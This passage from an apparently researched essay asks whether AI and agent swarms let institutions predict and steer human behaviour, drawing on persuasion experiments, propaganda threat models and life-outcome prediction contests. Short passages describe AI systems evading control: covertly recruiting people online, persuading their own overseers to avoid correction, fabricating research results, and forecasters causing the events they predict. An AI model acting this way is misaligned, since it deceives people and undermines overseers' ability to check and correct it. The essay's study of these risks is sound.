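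*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) says that claims about human group behaviour should be accepted only after a direct comparison with real data or established findings. The comparison is most convincing when the model can't have seen the answer. In *SocioVerse2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use simulated households and firms to estimate economic indices, such as consumer confidence, for dates after the model's training data ends. The estimates can then be checked against official figures. No official figures exist for the effects of a policy that a government never adopts, although a simulation would be most useful there.

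### Research on real people

A swarm can avoid the limits of simulation by collecting new data. To study why people miss medical appointments, for example, some agents could read earlier studies, propose explanations, and write questions to distinguish between them. Other agents could interview patients, follow up on unexpected answers, and design reminders based on what they learned. The swarm would then test the reminders on randomly chosen patients and use the results to plan the next round.

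Parts of this process already exist. Manning, Zhu and Horton's system, described earlier, tests its own hypotheses on simulated people and writes each hypothesis as equations stating what affects what. The language model predicted prices in the simulated auction poorly, but did much better when it could use equations fitted to the simulation's results. However, because the participants were simulated, the system could still learn only how the model simulates human behavior.

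*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns published studies into computer programs that can be run with simulated participants. One command shows participants something, another asks them a question, and ordinary code handles the rest. Twelve social scientists each used the tool to rebuild a study they knew, and together they reviewed 98 points that it had marked as missing, unclear or contradictory. They found it useful for preparing studies but insisted that simulated answers can't replace human ones. Because each program keeps the procedure separate from the participants, researchers could in principle adapt it to run the same study on real people.

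AI can already conduct the interviews. The digital twins described earlier came from two-hour conversations between an AI interviewer and 1,052 Americans. One person would need roughly a year to conduct those interviews, which total about 2,100 hours, but with enough computing power and willing participants, copies of the AI interviewer could finish them in an afternoon.

Asking real people can correct a mistake that simulating more people may repeat. If a model wrongly believes that patients miss appointments because they forget, all its copies will probably start from the same belief. A thousand simulated patients may confirm it, but real patients can contradict it by saying that they can't get time off work. A randomised trial can then show whether evening appointments help, even if every agent in the swarm expected reminders to work better.

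Human data have errors too. Verasight estimates that 0.5% to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them, and those who do may differ from everyone else. But these errors have different causes from the model's, so comparing human data with the model's answers can reveal mistakes that comparing copies of the model would miss.

The main limit on such research is likely to be the number of people available. A swarm can write 1,000 advertisements in minutes, and the best of 1,000 should be clearly better than the best of ten. Finding it is much harder. Suppose two advertisements differ by half a percentage point in their effect on how people vote. With a standard deviation of 50 points, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 157,000 people per advertisement:

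2 × 2.8² × 50² / 0.5² = 156,800

Testing 1,000 advertisements this way would take about 157 million people, roughly as many as vote in an American presidential election. The test would need far fewer people if an algorithm dropped weak advertisements early, or if a model picked the most promising ones before the trial. Even so, the swarm would need access to a very large audience.

Large numbers of tests also produce false discoveries. If 1,000 messages have no effect, about 25 will appear to work at the usual level of statistical significance. The swarm would have to test the apparent winners again on new people. It would also need accurate records, and Zhang and colleagues cite audits that found autonomous research agents making up results or departing from their announced plans. They also cite studies in which feedback from human researchers improved such work. A company could gain a great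 deal from agents that do most of the research, but for now it has good reason to keep people checking the results.

### Influencing people

A swarm of AI agents that posts messages and replies to people doesn't need an accurate model of each person if it can learn from their reactions. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect this to change political propaganda. Older networks of fake accounts were fairly easy to recognise because they mostly repeated the same message. The paper predicts that groups of AI agents will coordinate without constant instructions, find and join receptive communities, and vary their behaviour enough to pass as unrelated people. The agents could also keep testing messages and remain active for years.

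According to Schroeder and colleagues, the greatest immediate danger is a false impression of agreement. People often judge what is normal or true by what others seem to think. Reports from 50 strangers who independently noticed the same problem at a polling station are strong evidence. If one operator controls all 50 accounts, the reports are no better than a single one, but readers may still count 50 witnesses. Copies that share the same errors are useful to such an operator, provided nobody recognises them as copies.

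The paper predicts several further harms. Swarms could harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life, give different communities conflicting versions of events, and fill the web with false material that later AI models learn from. Exposing a swarm might do damage too, because people who know that many accounts are fake may stop trusting real ones.

Schroeder and colleagues present swarms as imminent, but they cite little evidence that earlier campaigns influenced people. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Field experiments on online influence have found small changes in attitudes or none. The paper also mentions AI-generated fake videos in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan and India, and invented news outlets. These cases prove that people use AI for propaganda,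 but they don't prove that it changed any votes.

The main reasons to expect larger effects are lower cost and faster adaptation. Human workers limited how much the Russian operation could write and how quickly it could change its approach, and AI removes much of that limit. Laboratory experiments also show that a single chatbot can change people's beliefs. But none of this evidence comes from a working swarm, and an operator that produces a hundred times as many posts may still reach mostly the same few users.

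Swarms also need feedback to improve, as the paper acknowledges. Likes and replies are easy to count, but a post can attract attention without changing anyone's mind. An operator who wants to influence votes rarely learns how the people who saw a message voted, and other events also affect their votes. A shop can record purchases, so training a swarm to sell would be much easier than training one to win elections.

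Schroeder and colleagues propose several defences. Platforms would continuously look for suspicious coordination between accounts and publish audits of their methods. Optional software on users' devices would label posts that probably come from a swarm. AI companies would test how persuasive their models are, mark AI-generated material, and support ways of proving where a message came from. An international observatory, backed by the United Nations, would collect evidence and publish warnings.

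Each defence has limits. A detector that looks for similar behaviour can miss agents that act differently and wrongly flag real citizens campaigning together. Marks on AI-generated text are of little use if an operator runs an open model that doesn't add them. The paper also recommends testing detectors on simulated swarms before elections. This could expose weaknesses, but a detector that stops a simulated attack may still fail against a real one. Independent audits would be especially valuable because they could measure how many real users a swarm reached, which matters more than how many accounts it had.

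Agents could also influence people openly, by giving them useful advice. In a hypothetical example from *What can we learn from a billion agents?*, a vision paper from MIT, a phone suggests going shopping at 8:45 instead of 8:30, while other people's phones suggest other times to prevent a crowd. The paper foresees systems that move from predicting collective behaviour to shaping it, and warns that they could enable unprecedented surveillance. If most people follow their assistant's suggestions out of convenience, whoever runs the assistants could redirect a crowd without changing anyone's opinions.

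### Access to people

Of the ways to use many agents, research on real people is the most likely to help AI understand people better than an institution's present methods do. Research agents can discover facts that the institution didn't know and the model hadn't learned, and use each result to choose the next test. A simulation can be cheaper than a survey and more reliable than a consultant's guess, but adding agents can't remove the errors they all share. Agents running an influence campaign may reach many people without finding out what works.

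Institutions have a large advantage here because they already have people to study. CVS, for example, could test its booster messages on 3.66 million patients. An AI company without such customers would have to pay for participants or work with someone who has them. A research swarm is therefore most likely to help a large company overtake its rivals and to widen the gap between that company and its customers.

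An AI system acting outside anyone's control would have to find its own research participants. It could contact people online through ordinary-looking accounts and record how they respond. Each attempt to persuade someone would then also provide data for the next. Whether this could give an AI more influence than an institution depends on how much its better predictions change what people do.

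## Whether better prediction gives more influence

A prediction can be accurate and still be useless for changing what people do, because it can rest on a reliable correlation without identifying what causes the behavior. Suppose a lender finds that customers who buy felt pads for their chair legs almost never miss a payment. It can profitably lend to people who buy the pads, but posting pads to everyone else won't make them repay. Buying the pads is a sign that someone is careful, and the lender can't make people careful.

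A predictor estimates E[y | x], the outcome y to expect from a person with characteristics x. To steer people, an institution needs to know the treatment effect of contacting them:

effect(x) = E[y | x, contacted] − E[y | x, not contacted]

Suppose a campaign can send 10,000 letters to one of two groups of voters. In the first, 90% will vote with or without a letter. In the second, 40% will vote without a letter and 43% with one. The letters would add no votes in the first group and 300 in the second. If the campaign had a model that predicted only the 90% and the 40%, it would have a perfect forecast of turnout without letters but wouldn't know which group to write to. The campaign couldn't learn the effect of a letter from records of people nobody contacted, however many records it had.

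Language models have some knowledge of causes. Their training text includes reports of experiments and people's explanations of why they changed their minds, which may be how GPT-4 could forecast the effects of survey experiments. A chatbot can also look for causes during a conversation. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay that draws heavily on the researcher Carl Shulman's ideas, notes that a persuader can choose better arguments if it knows the causal structure of someone's beliefs. For example, two people may oppose a nuclear power station, one because of the waste and the other because of the cost. They give a pollster the same answer, but a chatbot can ask for their reasons and tailor its argument to each.

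### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest test of AI persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges without losing pay. The average version of the chatbot shifted opinion by 9.4 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

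The experiments also measured how much each of several changes added to the effect:

| Change | Extra effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 |
| Ten times the effective compute in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
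| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |

The personal data were the participant's starting opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. No way of using this data increased persuasion by more than one point. Larger models were clearly more persuasive among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, but not reliably so among commercial models, whose developers use different training methods.

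The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open version of Llama from about six points to nine, roughly level with the older GPT-4o, so better prediction did produce more influence here. But the second model had learned from earlier attempts at persuasion to predict the effects of new ones, which is different from predicting what people think or do when left alone.

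The number of factual claims seems to matter most. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the chatbot. Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, a technique based on listening and sharing personal experiences, both worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts also made it less accurate, with 62% of its claims accurate compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive.

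An earlier experiment found a much larger effect from personal data. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With these facts, GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement. If human opponents succeeded with a third of people, GPT-4 would succeed with about 48%. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The same facts did not clearly help human opponents. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) took this result to suggest that personal data were crucial.

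The later evidence makes that unlikely. The debates had at most 150 pairs in each condition, so the estimate was very imprecise (plausible range 26% to 161%). The *Science* study had over 90 times as many participants and found only a small benefit. Still, neither experiment gave the model nearly as much information as the two-hour interviews used to build the best digital twins. Both also tested only information given to the model in advance, and a chatbot gets more information about people as they talk to it.

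A persuader might also benefit from knowing how someone weighs evidence. One model from behavioural economics describes this as:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

An ideal reasoner has α and β equal to 1. For someone with β equal to 0.5, evidence that should multiply the odds of a defendant's guilt by nine multiplies them by only three. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to argue criminal cases from historical London trials before simulated courts. Practice with several kinds of reasoner made the models 2.5% to 12% better at shifting beliefs than practice with ideal reasoners alone. But the courts were language models too, so nobody knows whether the advantage would carry over to people.

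### Against paid human persuaders

AI can now persuade strangers by text better than people who do it for a living. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), several leading models and human persuaders argued for British policies in online chats, while a comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. AI shifted opinions by about 13 points. Ordinary members of the public shifted them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The whole project, including a later test on charity donations, covered 6,923 people.

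The debaters had picked the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. Many then returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, their effect was 9.7 points, still about four below the AI's.

The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments as much weaker, but their ratings of how well they felt understood fell only about half as much. If the AI had won by understanding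 people better, it should have kept more of its lead when its messages were short.

The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship with whether people thought their partner had lied. Most of the persuasion had worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

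When people can see that an AI has misled them, they may start to resist. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with humans who earned money for persuading. The main experiment had 1,242 participants. People were paid for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a partner argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. They followed Claude 67.5% of the time and human partners 59.9%. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, compared with 82% when Claude argued for the right answers and 55% when it argued for the wrong ones.

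Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question but shrank by about one point with each further question. After people confidently rejected a false argument from Claude, they followed Claude less often (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). They did not react this way to human partners. Lies are unusually easy to notice in a quiz, though, and someone who hears a false statistic about immigration may never learn that it is false.

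### Opinions and actions

Institutions often care more about what people do than what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments that asked a total of 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject.

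Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the AI's effect on opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on signatures (correlation 0.05). In the second experiment, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The eight strategies differed fairly little in how many signatures they won, so the experiment could have missed a weak relationship. Even so, a campaign that chose messages by their predicted effect on opinion could end up with ones that are poor at getting supporters to act.

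AI also did well when the action cost money. In the comparison with canvassers, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by seven, although their firm had raised money for the charity for several years. When the participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

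### The argument from interaction time

*Risks from AI persuasion* accepts that brief attempts at persuasion usually fail. For example, only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The essay argues that evolution would have selected against people whom strangers could easily manipulate, so we shouldn't expect simple tricks to work. Friends and partners probably have much more influence because they spend so much time with a person. Institutions can't afford to give every citizen a charming and opinionated friend. If influence is limited mainly by time spent interacting with someone, AI could remove that limit without being any more persuasive than a person.

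The essay describes two ways this could happen. In the first, a companion bot forms an emotional bond with its user over several months and then influences their opinions roughly as much as a charismatic partner would, but its operator chooses which opinions it promotes. In the second, an assistant bot earns trust by being right about things the user can check, and the user then relies on it for things they can't check and lets it summarise the news. The essay gives each a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods, but calls these numbers "very made-up".

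People do seem willing to spend time with chatbots. *Artificial Influence* (2023) reports that Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Its average session had 23 exchanges, compared with nine when people text each other. According to the 2024 review, over 60% of participants in one role-play study said they had made a personal connection with a chatbot. But people can feel attached to a chatbot without being influenced by it. Even among couples, similar opinions don't prove that time together changes minds, because people tend to choose partners who already agree with them.

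*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested the argument as it applies to AI assistants. For four weeks, 3,160 registered voters in three American states used a chatbot built for the study, with web search, voice and other features of commercial products. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. The others kept the normal assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

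Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted them by about 21 points.

The study paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week with the assistant, yet basic income came up only about two or three times per person in eight weeks. For 40% of them it never came up, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. If the hidden messages affected only the people who saw them, the effect on those people was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034/0.6), still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks were therefore rare, and they also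 seem to be much weaker than a sustained argument.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that more hours with an AI automatically mean more influence. It is weaker evidence about companion bots, since eight weeks with a useful assistant is very different from a year with something a person loves. Participants' trust in the assistant rose only slightly during the first month, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The experiment also covered only one policy. An assistant that decides which news its user reads would have a chance to influence the user every day, and one that recommends products would have a chance whenever the user shops.

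### Compared with campaigns

Per person, the AI conversations look far more powerful than the campaign advertisements described earlier, which changed voting intentions by about one or two points. Much of this gap may exist because people's views on a policy are easier to change than their choice of candidate. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the same policies in experiments with more than 10,000 people. Claude was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher in the first experiment, and as real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds in the second. In the first, the chatbot and the video each raised support for a policy on college fees by about 13 points, of which about five remained after five weeks. The chatbots were older models instructed to emphasise listening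 and rapport, which later turned out to be less effective than facts. A current model would probably be more persuasive than the advertisements, provided people agreed to talk to it.

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. Recruiting people to talk to the chatbot through advertisements on Meta's platforms cost $3.68 per conversation, or about $74 per persuaded voter if one conversation in 20 persuades someone. Recruiting paid survey participants instead reduced this to $48. To get the $100 figure, they assumed that video advertisements cost $50 per 1,000 views and persuade one voter per 2,000 views.

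Whether chatbots or advertisements persuade voters more cheaply depends on how much of each method's effect would persist outside an experiment. Chen and colleagues assumed that advertisements would keep 1% of their effect and that chatbots would keep all of theirs. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, and the median was 14%. At the median, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot seven to ten times as much. But field experiments that find almost no effect from campaign contact support a figure closer to 1%, so it isn't clear which method is cheaper.

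Better or cheaper models wouldn't reduce the cost of finding people by much. Running the AI accounted for only about five cents of the $3.68. When Chen and colleagues offered a dollar for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that popular content can reach hundreds of times more people than typical content, but persuasive content is rarely hundreds of times more persuasive than typical content.

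A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy attention. If each conversation cost five cents and one in 20 succeeded, it could persuade a voter for a dollar, but only if users wanted to discuss the subject. It could also try to persuade users covertly. If the one-point effect that Velez and colleagues measured is real, a service with 100 million users could change a million people's answers. That could decide a close vote, although the company would risk exposure and a backlash. An outside campaign with a better model but no audience would have much less influence.

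### Persuasion and human control

*Artificial Influence* argues that highly persuasive AI could help take control of the future away from humans if it becomes common enough. People govern themselves partly by arguing with one another, and AI could take over much of that argument. This could happen without anyone intending it. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google had not designed it to persuade him of anything. The paper also discusses how prediction itself could lead to influence. A recommendation system rewarded for showing people what they will click on might change their tastes to make them easier to predict. Researchers have found such shifts in simulations, but it is unclear whether they happen on real platforms.

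*Risks from AI persuasion* describes how the damage could spread. Religions and political movements compete for followers, but they lose some of their message each time they pass it on. Persuasive AI could pass on the message more accurately, which would favour the movements that spread most aggressively. People might then avoid outside sources for fear of manipulation, until society splits into groups that can't reason together or correct their mistakes. The author considers this threat about a tenth as large as the threat from AI systems pursuing their own goals.

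The experiments give little support to the idea that AI will soon change the beliefs of whole societies. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to follow little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult. Its greater concern is that governments that control AI development could build their preferred version of events into the technology. Inattention also doesn't protect a small audience that has to listen. An AI that wanted to avoid correction would need to persuade only the people who check its work, and they have to read what it writes as part of their job.

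*Artificial Influence* considers banning persuasive AI, making AI systems identify themselves, building truthful AI, and using the law, and finds that none of these would fully solve the problem. If a ban applied only to companies, persuasive power could shift to states and criminals. Identification may do little, because Chen and colleagues found that Claude was just as persuasive when it said it was an AI as when it claimed to be human. Truthful AI would make no false claims but could still mislead by choosing which true ones to mention, and *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that enforcing truthfulness could lock in the assumptions of whoever decides what is true. Legal remedies depend on someone noticing the harm, but the hidden persuasion about basic income moved the average participant by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which no single user could have proved in court.

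## How far human behaviour can be predicted at all

Better models and larger swarms can help only with behaviour that is predictable in principle, so there may be a limit that neither AI nor institutions can pass. Researchers can roughly measure this limit for survey answers by asking people the same questions again, and people repeat only about four-fifths of their answers. Researchers can't rerun years of someone's life, so they have to estimate the limit indirectly for events such as losing a job or failing at school.

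### What more data could remove

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide prediction error into two parts. Let x be everything the forecaster has recorded about a person, y what happens to that person, and f(x) the forecast:

E[(y − f(x))²] = E[Var(y | x)] + E[(f(x) − E[y | x])²]

The error in a forecast has two parts. The irreducible error is the variance in outcomes among people with identical records. The learning error comes from the gap between the forecast and the true average outcome for people with the same record, and more cases or a better model can reduce it.

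Suppose that, among children with identical records, half end up with a grade average of 2.5 and half with 3.5. The best forecast for all of them is 3.0, with an expected squared error of 0.25. A model that forecasts 2.8 has an expected squared error of 0.29. Better training could remove the extra 0.04, but the 0.25 will remain as long as the forecaster has only those records.

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) stresses that error is irreducible only relative to a given set of information. If one more survey question revealed which children would get 3.5, the error in the example would fall to zero. Irreducible error therefore mixes missing information with chance, and a low score in a prediction contest doesn't show how much comes from each.

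### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known contest of this kind used a long-running study of American families who had a child in a large city around 2000. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave participants 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. Participants could also see six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. In all, 160 teams made valid submissions.

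The score was R², which compares a model with a forecast of the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error of always predicting the average)

The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than if you guessed the average for everyone (1 − √0.8). With an R² of 0.05, it is 2.5% smaller. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winning models. It used the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine.

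The teams used many different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most dissimilar submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. The teams also tended to be wrong about the same families, usually those with an unusual result, such as an eviction or very low grades. This suggests that missing information or chance limited the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did. However, all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families, which may also have been too few.

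### Why the predictions failed

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had much better or worse grades than the winning model predicted. Bella had a happy childhood and married parents with steady jobs. After the models' data had been collected, her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school, and in the one term that the survey asked about, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grade average was 1.75, while the model predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement and his grades recovered.

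For other children, the survey missed relevant circumstances that it could have recorded. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning and her grandparents gave her a home. Hennessey told the survey at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Hennessey's average was 1.25, compared with a prediction of 2.71.

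More questions might have helped with Lola and Hennessey, but no questionnaire at age nine could have recorded the later death of Bella's father. Extra questions also make a model harder to train. A model with 1,000 variables and every pairwise combination of them has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the Challenge provided training data on only 2,121 families. Lundberg and colleagues therefore expect low accuracy to be normal when researchers use long-running surveys to predict distant life events.

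They allow for exceptions when the time horizon is very short, such as a day, or when an outcome closely follows its own past values. Many commercial predictions fall under these exceptions. Predicting whether a weekly customer will return next week is much easier than the teams' task, and a school that logged Charles's activity every day could have noticed his bad term as it happened.

### Newer data and methods

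The Challenge covered only six outcomes, which might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average for everyone.

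Some outcomes were much more predictable, including the teenager's height (R² of 0.62) and household income (0.53). But the median gain from using complex models instead of a regression with a single variable was just 0.01. The gain for height was about 0.3, although a model with only two variables, the teenager's sex and height percentile at age nine, did about as well as the complex models. Combined scores, such as a hardship scale built from 11 answers, were more predictable than single answers (median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02), presumably because some of the noise in individual answers cancels out.

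The most demanding test of larger datasets was PreFer, a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a survey and from the national register. The survey had known outcomes for 987 people in its training data. The register had about four million people in its training data and decades of records on income, education, housing and family.

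The contest used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who had a child) and recall (the share of actual parents whom the model identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | F1, survey | F1, register |
|---|---|---|
| Basic demographics | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| People's stated plans to have children | 0.64 | not available |
| Transformer trained on life histories | not entered | 0.57 |
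| Fine-tuned language model | not entered | 0.57 |
| Best model, based on decision trees | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because births were more common in the survey sample. But when the researchers tested both winning models on the same people, the survey model still had smaller errors. Asking people about their plans was more useful than having their official records. This is a problem for governments that rely on records, but it could favour a company whose chatbot users talk about what they intend to do.

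To estimate the ceiling on predictability, Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose age, partnership and plans were fully known, and left only conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure to chance. Their estimate is a range because it is uncertain how many births result from contraceptive failure. The winning survey model fell short of even the lower estimate, so better information or methods might still help. But the true ceiling may be lower than the simulation suggests, because it leaves out unexpected events such as losing a job or separating from a partner. Training on more people would achieve little, since the register model barely improved after about 100,000 training cases.

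Researchers are also converting life histories into text so that language models can apply what they learned in training. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) does this with survey data and a 24-billion-parameter model, and *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) does it with official records. Free text can also contain information that standard variables miss. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics* used essays by Britons born in 1958. However, predictions can be more accurate than those from genetic data and still have large errors for individuals.

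None of this has yet overturned the Challenge's main result. PreFer compared language-model methods directly with conventional ones, and the language-model methods did not perform best. Those entries date from 2024 and used limited computing power, so current models might do better, particularly if they can use people's own accounts of their plans. There is strong evidence that distant life events are hard to predict, but much weaker evidence that today's best scores are close to the highest achievable.

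### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even a forecaster with perfect information can still be wrong if people react to the forecast. Suppose a candidate would get a vote share of 0.40 with no published forecast, but some voters like to back a winner, so publishing a forecast p makes the share 0.40 + 0.2p. Publishing 0.40 raises the share to 0.48, so the forecast is wrong. Publishing 0.48 raises it to 0.496, so that forecast is wrong too. Only a forecast of 0.50 comes true, because 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.50.

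In 1954, Herbert Simon showed that, under fairly general conditions, there is an election forecast that stays correct after voters react to its publication. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, published the same year, did the same for a wider class of social predictions. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the resulting outcome, both between 0 and 1. If p is 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and if p is 1, it can't be higher. So if R has no jumps, the outcome must equal the forecast for at least one value of p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to many quantities at once.

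Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, argues that even when a correct forecast exists, finding it requires knowing how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. If voters in the example react half as strongly as expected, publishing a forecast of 0.50 produces a share of only 0.45. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in some otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

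There may also be no correct forecast when the response to it changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a pupil has a 45% chance of graduating without extra help and a 65% chance with it, and the school helps everyone with a forecast below 50%. Any forecast below 50% triggers help and raises the chance to 65%, while any forecast of 50% or more leaves it at 45%, so no single forecast is correct.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can get around this by randomising. In the example, it could publish a figure just below 50% a quarter of the time and one just above 50% otherwise. On average, half of such pupils would then graduate, as predicted, but chance would decide who got help. The proof is part of performative prediction, the study of forecasts that affect their own outcomes. Perdomo also shows that an algorithm can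 learn suitable forecasts by publishing many of them and observing the results, without knowing in advance how people react. This suits a platform that makes millions of predictions a day much better than it suits a pollster with one election.

A forecaster may do even better by influencing the outcome. Suppose that publishing a probability p that a bank will fail makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.6p, because depositors panic. The honest forecast is 0.75, which is still accurate after it is published, and its expected squared error is 0.19. Announcing that the bank will certainly fail raises the true probability to 0.9 and lowers the expected error to 0.10. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* describes this incentive for AI forecasters, which can improve their scores by making the world more predictable as well as by being accurate. A developer who rewards only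 accuracy could therefore train a system to cause the events it predicts.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data may break down when a government tries to exploit them, because people change their expectations. This is now called the Lucas critique. For example, past data might show that unemployment is low when inflation is high. If a government deliberately raises inflation to create jobs, workers may come to expect higher prices and demand higher wages, and the extra jobs disappear. Even a very large model's predictions can be wrong for this reason if it is trained on old records. A trial of the new policy can show how people respond to it, but a short trial may end before they have fully adapted.

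Secrecy avoids some of these problems. A campaign that keeps its forecast private doesn't create a bandwagon, although acting on the forecast can still change the result. A lender that rejects someone as too risky, for instance, never learns whether that person would have repaid. An institution that can control people's options may hardly need a forecast, as when employers deduct tax from wages.

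### Whether social life is unpredictable in principle

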